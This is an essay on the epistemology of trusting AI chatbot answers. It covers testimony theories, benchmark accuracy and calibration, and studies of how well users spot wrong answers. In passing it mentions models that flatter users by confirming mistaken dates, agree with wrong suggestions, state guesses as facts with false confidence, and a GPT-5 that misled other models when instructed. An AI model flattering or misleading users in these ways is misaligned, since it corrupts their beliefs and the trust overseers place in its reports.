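One detail of Sparrow and Flenady's argument is out of date. They observe that ChatGPT could say that a red thing isn't green but couldn't stop at a red light. Models now also work as agents, which can judge a download unsafe and then leave it alone. Some still fail Brandom's test, like the Qwen model that could name the more reliable observer but ignored this when choosing what to believe. But Sparrow and Flenady's main premise doesn't depend on what chatbots could do in 2024, because even a model that passed the test would not be responsible in their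 sense.

They conclude that AI output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it. This sounds too strong, since even a parrot's squawk is evidence. But they don't require the person vouching to be able to explain how the machine works. It can be anyone who has watched it perform well over time and whose judgement others respect. A user who has checked many of a model's answers could presumably do this for herself. Vouching then requires much the same evidence as local reductionism, plus a willingness to take the blame if the model is wrong.

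Most users will want somebody else to vouch for the model. A hospital that has tested a diagnostic system on its own patients can vouch for it, and staff can rely on the hospital's word. The developer of a general chatbot is in a weaker position because it can't check each answer and often warns users that the chatbot makes mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady add that it may be unfair to hold people responsible for statements they could not check. On an assurance view, then, the user's right to believe that the bridge opened in 1931 depends on whether anybody vouches for that answer, and usually nobody does.

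### The function of informing

Graham's account bases the right to trust on the function of producing true beliefs, so it could more easily extend to AI output. Roughly, something has a function if its useful effects explain why it exists or persists. The function of hearts is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped well survived.

AI output may have a function in this sense. Developers keep the versions of a model that do best in tests and in users' ratings. If correct answers earn those ratings, the model writes as it does partly because its answers inform people. But users may also give high ratings to answers that flatter them or sound impressive. A model could then have the function of pleasing people, which it would perform well by telling a user that her mistaken date was right.

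In a 2023 talk that Iizuka describes, the philosopher Adam Carter used Graham's account to defend an anti-reductionist view of ChatGPT. Carter was optimistic because users can filter what ChatGPT tells them. This makes the right to trust depend on how good their filters are, and a filter that works on people might not work on AI. People tend to treat even simple programs as if they were human, a habit called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. Iizuka worries that this habit would lead users to apply the wrong filter without noticing.

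### Whether AI output means anything

The arguments so far assume that the model's answer has a meaning, in this case a claim about when the bridge opened. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

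Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. What she said seems false, although her listeners would naturally interpret her words in the sense that makes them true. So her intention must determine what "bat" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because a speaker's intentions also determine which language or dialect she is using. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The intentions need not be conscious, but something in the speaker must connect the word with one meaning rather than the other.

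They argue that nothing in a language model does this, but several of their premises about how models work are out of date or too simple. They describe models as trained purely on text, but many current ones also learn from images. They say training consists entirely of predicting the next piece of text, which leaves out reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They also say a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the first step of processing. Later steps change the numbers to reflect the surrounding words, and did so even in models from before 2020.

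These corrections don't refute the argument, because telling two kinds of bat apart may still fall short of intending to talk about one of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have an argument that doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community whose language has English grammar but quite different meanings, and whose texts happen to show the same statistical patterns as English texts. A model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on English, so nothing inside it could determine which language it was using. This is a good argument about a model trained only on text, but it is weaker for one that also learned from labelled photographs, because the photographs labelled "bat" would show different things in the two communities.

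Other philosophers think words can get their meaning from outside the speaker. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats this, she says something false about Peano, even though she has never met him and knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who use it to refer to him. If a model picks up his name from those people's writing, perhaps it can refer to him too.

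Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must intend to use the name as others do. If she decided to call her pet aardvark "Peano", she would no longer be talking about the mathematician. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid this reply by dropping the intention requirement for AI. They suggest that a name in a model's output can refer to whatever mainly caused the information the model connects with it.

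Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, even though a photocopier has no intentions, because the machine preserves what Carson meant. They deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. But a model that finds "1931" on a page and repeats it is much more like a photocopier than a model that answers from its parameters is, so their conclusion is least convincing for answers based on a web search.

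Even if they are right, users can still learn from AI. Readers interpret the output as though a competent speaker had produced it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". A user who asks which mammals can fly and gets the answer "a bat" takes the word to mean the animal, because only that reading is relevant. She can gain a true belief this way, and often knowledge. On this view it isn't knowledge from testimony, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open what kind it is.

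Another objection is that the output, though meaningful, is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is produced without concern for whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, because a liar cares what the truth is and wants to hide it. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit of this kind, because it is designed to write text that looks human rather than text that is true.

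This premise, too, describes a model that has only learned to predict text better than it describes one that developers have rewarded for correct answers or given a search engine. More importantly, something indifferent to truth can still be reliable, as a thermometer is. A model's answer can likewise be good evidence of when something happened, whatever the model cares about. The objection does remove one reason for trust, since a speaker who cares about the truth may notice a mistake and correct it without being asked.

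### Testimony, instrument reading or make-believe

If AI output isn't ordinary testimony, it might be more like a gauge reading. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as a series of good results or a recommendation. He thinks our senses are different, because evolution gave us both the senses and the right to rely on them.

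Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes technology-based belief as a third category, alongside beliefs from testimony and from instruments. It covers beliefs that people get from ordinary-language statements made by something that isn't human. Freiman argues that AI output doesn't fit theories of testimony, which generally require a testifier who intends to tell people something, can be held responsible for it and can be an object of trust. Machines supposedly meet none of these conditions. AI output doesn't fit theories of instruments either, because they deal with signs such as a fuel gauge or a green light and barely cover machines that produce whole sentences.

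In an earlier chapter, Freiman and Boaz Miller used the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that resembles testimony in some conditions but lacks a human speaker. They listed several differences from human testimony, describing machine statements as scripted in advance, limited to the situations for which someone had programmed them, and never playful. None of this is true of current language models. The other main difference they listed, that a machine lacks a human being's moral worth, doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

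Iizuka objects that Freiman doesn't explain when a technology-based belief would be justified. The user can conclude from the new category that she has not heard testimony or read an instrument, but she still can't tell whether she may believe the date.

Other philosophers still count beliefs formed from machine output as testimony-based. Christopher Green argues that such a belief is based on testimony if it has the same content and status as a belief from a person, and if the user forms it with the same abilities and has the same experience. This fits a user who reads "1931" on a screen and believes it without thinking about who or what wrote it. Freiman objects that this view would blur the distinction between human and non-human agents, but Green's criterion is about the hearer, so it doesn't require attributing intentions or responsibility to the machine.

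Billy Wheeler proposes that a machine can testify if it is able to deceive people or withhold information when the situation calls for it. Iizuka doubted that the ChatGPT of 2023 could do this. That doubt now looks out of date, since GPT-5 misled other models when researchers instructed it to. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also uses an argument from deception to defend AI testimony, and concludes that Freiman's quasi-testimony is unnecessary. But if a model qualifies as a testifier because it can deceive, that ability also gives users a new reason for caution.

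Philosophers may be able to apply the theory of testimony to AI output without deciding what that output is. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, in the way that scientists treat one thing as a model of another. This leaves the concept of testimony unchanged, and philosophers can still ask about AI the questions they ask about people, such as which of several supposed experts to believe. The answers carry over only where AI systems and people are alike in the relevant respects.

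Rico Hauswald goes further and argues for revising the concept of an epistemic authority so that it can apply to AI. Roughly, a source is an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than she is to find the truth on some subject. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues the opposite, that no AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions.

Whether a model counts as an authority matters most to philosophers who think that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. Suppose the user remembers a ferry where the bridge now stands, and so thinks there is only a 10% chance that 1931 is correct. The model would have a 90% chance of giving this date if it were correct and a 10% chance if it were wrong. If the model's verdict replaces her own reasons, she should now be 90% confident in the date. If she combines it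 with what she remembers, she should be only 50% confident. Combining them seems safer, whether or not the model is an authority, because even an accurate model can lack something that she knows.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but denies that people who treat it as meaningful are confused. He argues that they are playing a game of make-believe, in which the chatbot is a fictional character and its output is a prop. He limits this account to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and allows that later systems might really use language.

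Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had believed the program was a person, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory accepts that some people have false beliefs about chatbots, including those who argue with a bot online without realising what it is.

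People can use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and he learns where Crotone is. Mallory compares a chatbot with a pocket calculator, which doesn't know what numerals mean. We treat the marks on the calculator's screen as an answer, and we learn from them because they reliably match correct arithmetic. People can also treat a Ouija board's words as answers, but nothing reliably connects those words with the facts. Whether a chatbot is more like the calculator or the Ouija board depends on its training and design, and Mallory doesn't try to settle this for chatbots in general.

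Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user takes the output. A user who takes it at face value treats the AI as a testifier, while one who interprets it before believing anything treats the AI as an instrument. For example, someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and believes it is 1:45. People can be instruments in this sense too. According to a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy got stock tips from a shoeshine boy shortly before the crash of 1929 and took them as a sign that it was time to sell.

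Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing a battle. A philosopher who knows this can substitute the right word and still use the translation. For this kind of use, consistency matters more than accuracy. People can correct for a clock that is always ten minutes fast, but not for one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

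Treating a person this way may be disrespectful, and asking her the same question twenty times to learn her habits would be rude. Neither is much of a problem with a chatbot, and its millions of users can tell each other about its quirks. But developers replace their models often, so a correction that worked last month may introduce an error today. This approach also works only for errors with a pattern. A user can correct a translation she knows to be skewed, but she can't work out the correct date just from knowing that a model sometimes gets dates wrong.

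### What the classification leaves open

If the model's answer is an instrument reading, Sosa's account requires the user to have some basis for thinking the model is reliable, either from her own experience or from people who have tested it. A local reductionist would ask for the same if the model were a person. Mallory's make-believe account leads to a similar requirement, because the system's reliability is what separates a calculator from a Ouija board.

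If an AI's answer is testimony, anti-reductionists hold that a user may believe it unless she has a reason to doubt it. But almost everyone who uses AI has heard that it makes mistakes, and this could be a standing defeater, a reason for doubt that exists before the model answers anything. She would then need evidence that the model is reliable on questions like hers, which is also what reductionists require.

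The anti-reductionist might reply that people make mistakes too, and that an entitlement to trust a speaker never guaranteed that the speaker was right. This is convincing if a model is wrong once in a thousand answers, but less so if it is wrong three times in ten. Burge's version sets a low bar, and a source that is right 70% of the time meets it because it still gives more reason to believe than to disbelieve. On Fricker's weaker idea of a defeater, a 30% error rate would surely remove the presumption that an answer is true.

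A user's reason to doubt an answer also depends on which error rate she knows. Suppose a model is right about 98% of famous bridges and 70% of small-town ones, and nine in ten questions are about famous bridges. It is then right about 95% of the time overall. A user who knows only the overall figure seems to have little reason to doubt that the bridge opened in 1931, although three in ten answers about bridges like hers are wrong. Learning the 70% figure would give her a much better reason for doubt, even though the model's reliability would not have changed.

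Trusting a speaker by default is most attractive when the listener has no evidence for or against the speaker, as when a traveller asks a stranger for directions. AI users are seldom in that position, because they have usually heard something about how often models are right, even if it was about an older model or a different kind of question.

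## What evidence users have that an AI answer is reliable

A local reductionist would say the user may believe that the bridge opened in 1931 only if she has evidence that the model is reliable on questions like hers. She could look for that evidence in the answer itself, in her own experience with the model, or in published tests.

### How people judge claims online

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) reviews five methods people use to decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that none works well for chatbots. He finished the article in 2024 and took his main example from ChatGPT 3.5, so some of his reasons apply better to current chatbots than others.

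People often believe a claim because its source has authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have authority, because it has a model of what people write but none of the world they write about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases existed, and it answered that they were in legal databases, which it could not search. Magnus adds that accurate quotation calls for an ordinary database search. Many current systems do search databases and the web, so this objection now applies mainly to answers from memory. A source also doesn't seem to need a model of the world to have authority, since a railway timetable has no such model and people rightly rely on it.

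Writing style is weaker evidence of reliability than it used to be, because a chatbot can write like a physicist even when its physics is wrong. Its wrong answers are about as likely to be fluent as its right ones. Better models don't solve this problem, because they write well about everything.

Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in philosophy, and it once explained that the name came from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis, because two of the names don't match. But Magnus thinks this check can only be used to reject answers. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, we can usually assume that she isn't guessing, whereas a chatbot may present a guess as a fact. For example, it might date a bridge to 1931 when 1929 and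 1934 are also plausible.

Someone who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part first. Magnus calls this calibration, but that word has a different meaning in statistics, so "spot check" is clearer. Spot checks work on people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about a well-known argument related to the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, and then often gave terrible ones about the thesis itself. When he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. Asking about the well-known argument first had made a false answer about the thesis more likely.

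Current models are much better but still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) points out that models that help to prove major theorems can fail to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Success on hard questions is therefore poor evidence of success on easy ones. A user who wants to know about small-town bridges should test the model on that subject.

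The remaining method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them reports. Asking one chatbot several times is a bad way to do this, because its answers are not independent. Repetition can still expose a guess, since a model that answers 1931 and then 1934 to the same question must be wrong at least once. Magnus asks why a user who intends to consult other sources anyway would use a chatbot at all. He thinks the internet offers many alternatives that are less exciting but more trustworthy.

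On some subjects, there is evidence that chatbots do at least as well as search engines. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) compared the two directly and found what its title states. In a later test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

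### Why there is no single figure

Magnus doesn't think a single figure for how often a chatbot is right would make sense, although it would be the most direct evidence of reliability. A figure for ChatGPT would not apply to Gemini, developers change their systems even between major updates, and accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the question. He adds that even someone who knew every detail of a model's design and training could not work out how likely an answer was to be true.

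*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reported that the best model in April 2026, GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the company's newer version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out the questions that had become too easy. A user who relied on the April figure in December would have badly underestimated the best models.

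Accuracy can also depend on which company runs a model. Companies that host open-weight models often compress them or limit the length of their answers to save money. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers 103 such services, and 24 of them scored significantly lower than Artificial Analysis' own copies of the same models.

Kelly and colleagues measured how repeating or varying a question affects whether AI models answer it correctly. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and gave them to 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

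Part of this drop is unavoidable. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also built the groups around questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to someone who types a question about a date. The single-try figure applies to someone who asks once. The lower figure matters to a business that needs the same task done correctly every time, and to anyone who trusts an answer because the model answered a friend's similar question correctly.

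Magnus is right that no single figure could describe a chatbot's reliability, but this is true of people too. Fricker's response was to ask about a particular speaker on a particular subject. The changes Magnus describes are also sometimes small. For example, the three best settings of Fable 5.2, which differ in how much effort the model puts into an answer, scored 77%, 78% and 79% for accuracy.

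### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% is not the probability that one of its answers is right, because the model sometimes declines to answer. The user has an answer in front of her, so she needs to know how often the model is right when it gives one:

P(right given answered) = share right / (share right + share wrong)

Artificial Analysis doesn't directly report how often a model is right when it gives an answer, but this can be estimated from the net score, which is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrong. It gave no answer or a partly right one to the other 9%. Leaving those aside, about 87% of its answers were right (79 out of 91).

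The company does report a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

This rate is about 57% (12/21) for Fable 5.2, but only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon could answer only half the questions correctly, it would get about 2% of all the questions wrong (4% of the other half) and decline the rest, so about 96% of the answers it gave would be right. A user may therefore have better reason to believe a model that can answer fewer questions correctly but usually declines the ones it can't.

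Models are quickly becoming more willing to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the lowest guessing rate of any model was 28% in November 2025 and had fallen to 17% by April 2026, before the questions changed. The models that knew the most did not guess the least. But a low rate is not enough evidence of reliability by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%.

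### Whether cited pages support the answer

These figures are for factual recall. A model that searches the web can also cite its sources, which lets the user check an answer without knowing the model's record. This works only if the cited page supports the answer.

Journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 responses to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union, which coordinated the work, reported in its press release (EBU (2025)) that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of responses, and 20% had major accuracy problems. A response with a sourcing problem can still be true, but a user cannot confirm it from the cited page.

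An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of responses. In the later study by the EBU and BBC, the share had fallen to 37%, counting only the responses that the BBC assessed. The assistants have changed a great deal since then, and these figures probably overstate how often current ones go wrong. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

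Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a smaller project of this kind in 2026. It asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many answers as accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as UK-wide. They were also inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.

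Citations help only users who open them, and just one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

### Choosing the comparison class

In the EBU's study, 76% of Gemini's responses across all countries had a significant problem, compared with around half in the BBC's part of the study. Neither figure is wrong, but a British user and a Czech user should draw different conclusions from them. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Every question belongs to many groups of similar questions, and the model's accuracy may differ between them.

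In the earlier bridge example, the model was much less accurate about small-town bridges than overall. Now suppose the user half remembers a date and asks, "It opened in 1934, didn't it?" Models sometimes agree with a user who is wrong, so the wording of the question may affect accuracy. The table gives invented test results for the same model, each with a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy.

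| Questions counted | Right answers | Accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions about bridges | 9,520 of 10,000 | 95% | 95–96% |
| Small-town bridges | 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67–73% |
| Small-town bridges, with a date suggested by the user | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40–70% |

The first figure is the most precise but the least useful, because nine in ten of the questions were about famous bridges. The last group is most like her question, but with only 40 answers, the result could easily be 15 points too high or too low. She could reasonably start from the 70% figure for small-town bridges and use the closer cases to adjust it. If she gives the 70% as much weight as 40 answers, 28 of them right, her estimate becomes (28 + 22) / (40 + 40), or about 63%.

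Users should therefore judge an answer by the model's accuracy on the narrowest group of questions that is large enough to measure, counting only the questions it answered. The group should be narrowed only in ways that affect accuracy. For example, it makes sense to separate questions about small towns from questions about big cities, but not questions asked on Tuesdays from those asked on Wednesdays.

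An ordinary user can find a model's overall accuracy in a few minutes, if she knows that such tests exist and which model she is using. Its accuracy on her kind of question is much harder to find. Artificial Analysis shows results by field but scales them against other models' results, so it is easier to see which model is best at law than how often its legal answers are right. She is unlikely to find a figure for questions about small-town bridges, let alone for those that suggest a date.

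Experts have the same difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Few individual users have time to test models on their own tasks this way.

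### Calibration and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence might fill this gap, because it applies to the specific answer rather than to an average. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct.

A model's confidence can be calibrated and still not help a user judge a particular answer. Suppose one model gives 95% confidence for every answer about bridges, while another gives 98% for famous bridges and 70% for small-town ones. If both have the accuracy in the earlier example, both are calibrated. But the first model's confidence is the same for the 1931 date as for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the user learns only its average accuracy. Only the second model's confidence shows her that the 1931 date is less certain.

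The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, captures both qualities. It is the average of

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The first model scores about 0.046 and the second 0.039. A model that wants the best score must also state its true confidence, since exaggerating or understating it makes the expected score worse.

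Some public tests have begun to reward calibration. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores its Decision Index, a test of models that specialise in making decisions, by giving right answers more than 50 points out of 100 and wrong answers fewer. Greater confidence moves the score further from 50. Such a score would not reward calibration if the points rose and fell in direct proportion to confidence, because a model would then do best by claiming to be certain of any answer that was more likely right than wrong.

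The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, found that the leading models of the time were poorly calibrated on very hard questions, often giving wrong answers with high confidence. Those models are now old, and the questions were much harder than most that users ask. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* notes that the International AI Safety Report still concluded in February 2026 that leading models gave confident wrong answers at significant rates.

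Declining to answer is the simplest way for a model to express low confidence, and the December figures suggest that its usefulness depends on the model. If Fable 5.2 answers rather than declines, the probability that it is right rises from 79% to about 87%. If Gemini 4 Carbon could answer half the questions correctly, the fact that it answered would raise the probability from 50% to 96%.

So a high stated confidence is good evidence only if somebody has checked that this model is right more often when it is more confident, on questions of roughly this kind. Without such a check, it is one more unsupported statement from the same source, like the assurance that ChatGPT gave the lawyer. An expression of doubt is different, because it needs no track record to matter. Even an anti-reductionist loses the right to believe a speaker who admits to guessing. (How users react to confident wording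 is a separate question from whether it is good evidence.)

### Relying on other people's tests

For a reductionist, a user's own spot checks are the purest evidence, but the user would need a lot of them. If the model gets 20 small-town dates right, its error rate on such dates could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would answer all 20 correctly about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, she would have to check about 300 answers without finding a mistake, and the developer might replace the model before she finished.

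Organisations can test AI answers on behalf of millions of people. Which?, a British consumer group, tested AI search tools on everyday questions and found they often made mistakes and sometimes gave risky advice. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has published an open set of questions about British public services, and its research director, Elena Simperl, says current systems answer such questions very inconsistently. These tests are much closer to what many people ask than a general examination is.

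But a published test result is also testimony. A strict reductionist could not use it without checking it, while Fricker's local reductionism allows users to rely on it. The user then has to judge the testers instead of the model. This is usually easier, because testers are people or organisations with names and reputations, they explain their methods, and others can often repeat their work. Testers also fit the assurance view, unlike the model, because they take responsibility for the result.

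Testers can have a stake in the results. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google's model came first on a factual test that Google had created. The test also checked some answers against Wikipedia, so a model that repeated a Wikipedia error would have scored a point. If a company and an independent tester get similar results using different questions, that is better evidence than either result alone.

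Developers may also train models on the questions, deliberately or because the questions are on the web. Similarly, Magnus notes that a chatbot that stops making a famous mistake may have improved in general or may only have learned to avoid that mistake. Publicity doesn't always correct even the one mistake. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

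Testers can keep their questions secret to prevent this. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or answers. In its factual test, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so models do not seem to have gained much by seeing the public ones. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and the company did find some faulty questions to correct when it revised its test.

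For common subjects, then, a user can meet the local reductionist's demand fairly well with several independent tests. These tests are better than her own experience for choosing a model and for estimating how often it is right about law or medicine. They give her only a rough starting point for judging an answer about when a small town's bridge opened. Spot-checking similar dates would improve that estimate, but if the model cites the town archive, opening that page will take less time and give her better evidence about this date.

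## Whether users can tell good AI answers from bad ones

Users who can't find test results for questions like theirs can still judge the answer itself. Philosophers who say people may trust by default if they watch for errors are relying on that judgement. How well users judge answers depends on *h*, the share of correct AI answers they accept, and *f*, the share of wrong ones they accept. Many studies measure only average trust in AI, which can rise or fall without users getting better at finding mistakes.

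### Average trust and discrimination

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, gave 4,927 American adults answers to nine search questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Li and Aral kept the text of the answers the same but randomly varied what appeared with it. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

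Adding references with links raised trust by 0.09 points, which is small but unlikely to be chance. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but they didn't react to a bad link there either.

The bad link was a reason to doubt the answer, but participants' trust hardly changed. This doesn't prove that people would miss a false answer, because the link didn't affect whether the text was true. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also reports that citations make people trust a chatbot's answer more.

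Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly measured how well people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones. They showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and each of the 301 participants judged 40 of them.

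When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who can't tell them apart. The models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary wording conveyed little of it.

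### Accurate and inaccurate advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted on a health website. Four doctors graded the answers. Then 96 people without medical training read some of them and called 95% of the accurate answers valid, but also 87% of the inaccurate ones. They called only 81% of doctors' replies valid and found those replies harder to understand, so they may have mistaken clarity for accuracy.

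GPT-3 is a very old model, and the inaccurate group included answers that most of the doctors had graded "maybe" rather than wrong. In a newer study, people were much better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Europe, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Averaged over the conversations, participants judged accurate advice to be accurate 75% of the time and inaccurate advice to be accurate 23% of the time.

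The two studies' results probably differ partly because of the kind of mistakes they used. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice, and such errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes unintentionally. The conversations also covered common complaints, which many people know something about. However, the study is limited because the researchers judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician, and showed every participant the conversations in the same order.

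In both studies, people only read the advice. The experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 participants, tested what people do when they can consult an assistant while solving a problem. The problems were designed to tempt people into quick wrong answers. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some problems and wrong on others. Participants chose to consult it more than half the time.

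People working alone got about 46% of the problems right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. With access to an AI assistant, they got 71% right when its answers were correct and 31% when its answers were wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they were wrong. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the pattern.

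Futurism's *Just Giving Up* gives the two rates that the filter formula needs. In the experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. These are almost the same as the 95% and 80% assumed earlier for the trusting receiver. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is

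0.9 × 0.927 / (0.9 × 0.927 + 0.1 × 0.798) = 0.913

or 91.3%, compared with 90% for someone who accepts everything. Out of 1,000 answers, these users would reject 20 of the 100 wrong ones, along with 66 of the 900 right ones. (A right answer rejected is not always lost, because the user may still work it out for herself.)

The benefit is only slightly larger for a less reliable model. The next table is for a model whose answers are right 70% of the time, as in the example of small-town bridges, so a user who accepted every answer would also be right 70% of the time.

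| Study | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | 95% | 87% | 72% |
| *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* | 93% | 80% | 73% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 75% | 23% | 89% |

Each study defines "accepting" advice slightly differently, and calling advice valid is easier than acting on it. The experimenters also made the AI wrong far more often than a good current model is on everyday questions. People used to a mostly reliable assistant may have relied on habits that are sensible in ordinary use but worked badly in the laboratory.

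None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. Users could therefore become worse at finding errors even as more of their beliefs are true.

### Which cues still work

People judge human speakers partly by how fluently they talk, how much detail they give and whether they hesitate. Fluency doesn't help them judge a chatbot because, as Magnus pointed out, its wrong answers are about as fluent as its right ones.

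Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of AI explanations, from a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence to a paragraph of about 100 words. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Hesitation could still be useful, because a model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference, and that participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. A model may therefore have to state its doubt outright for users to notice it. The stated doubt also has to match how likely the answer is to be wrong, and users can't check that from the wording.

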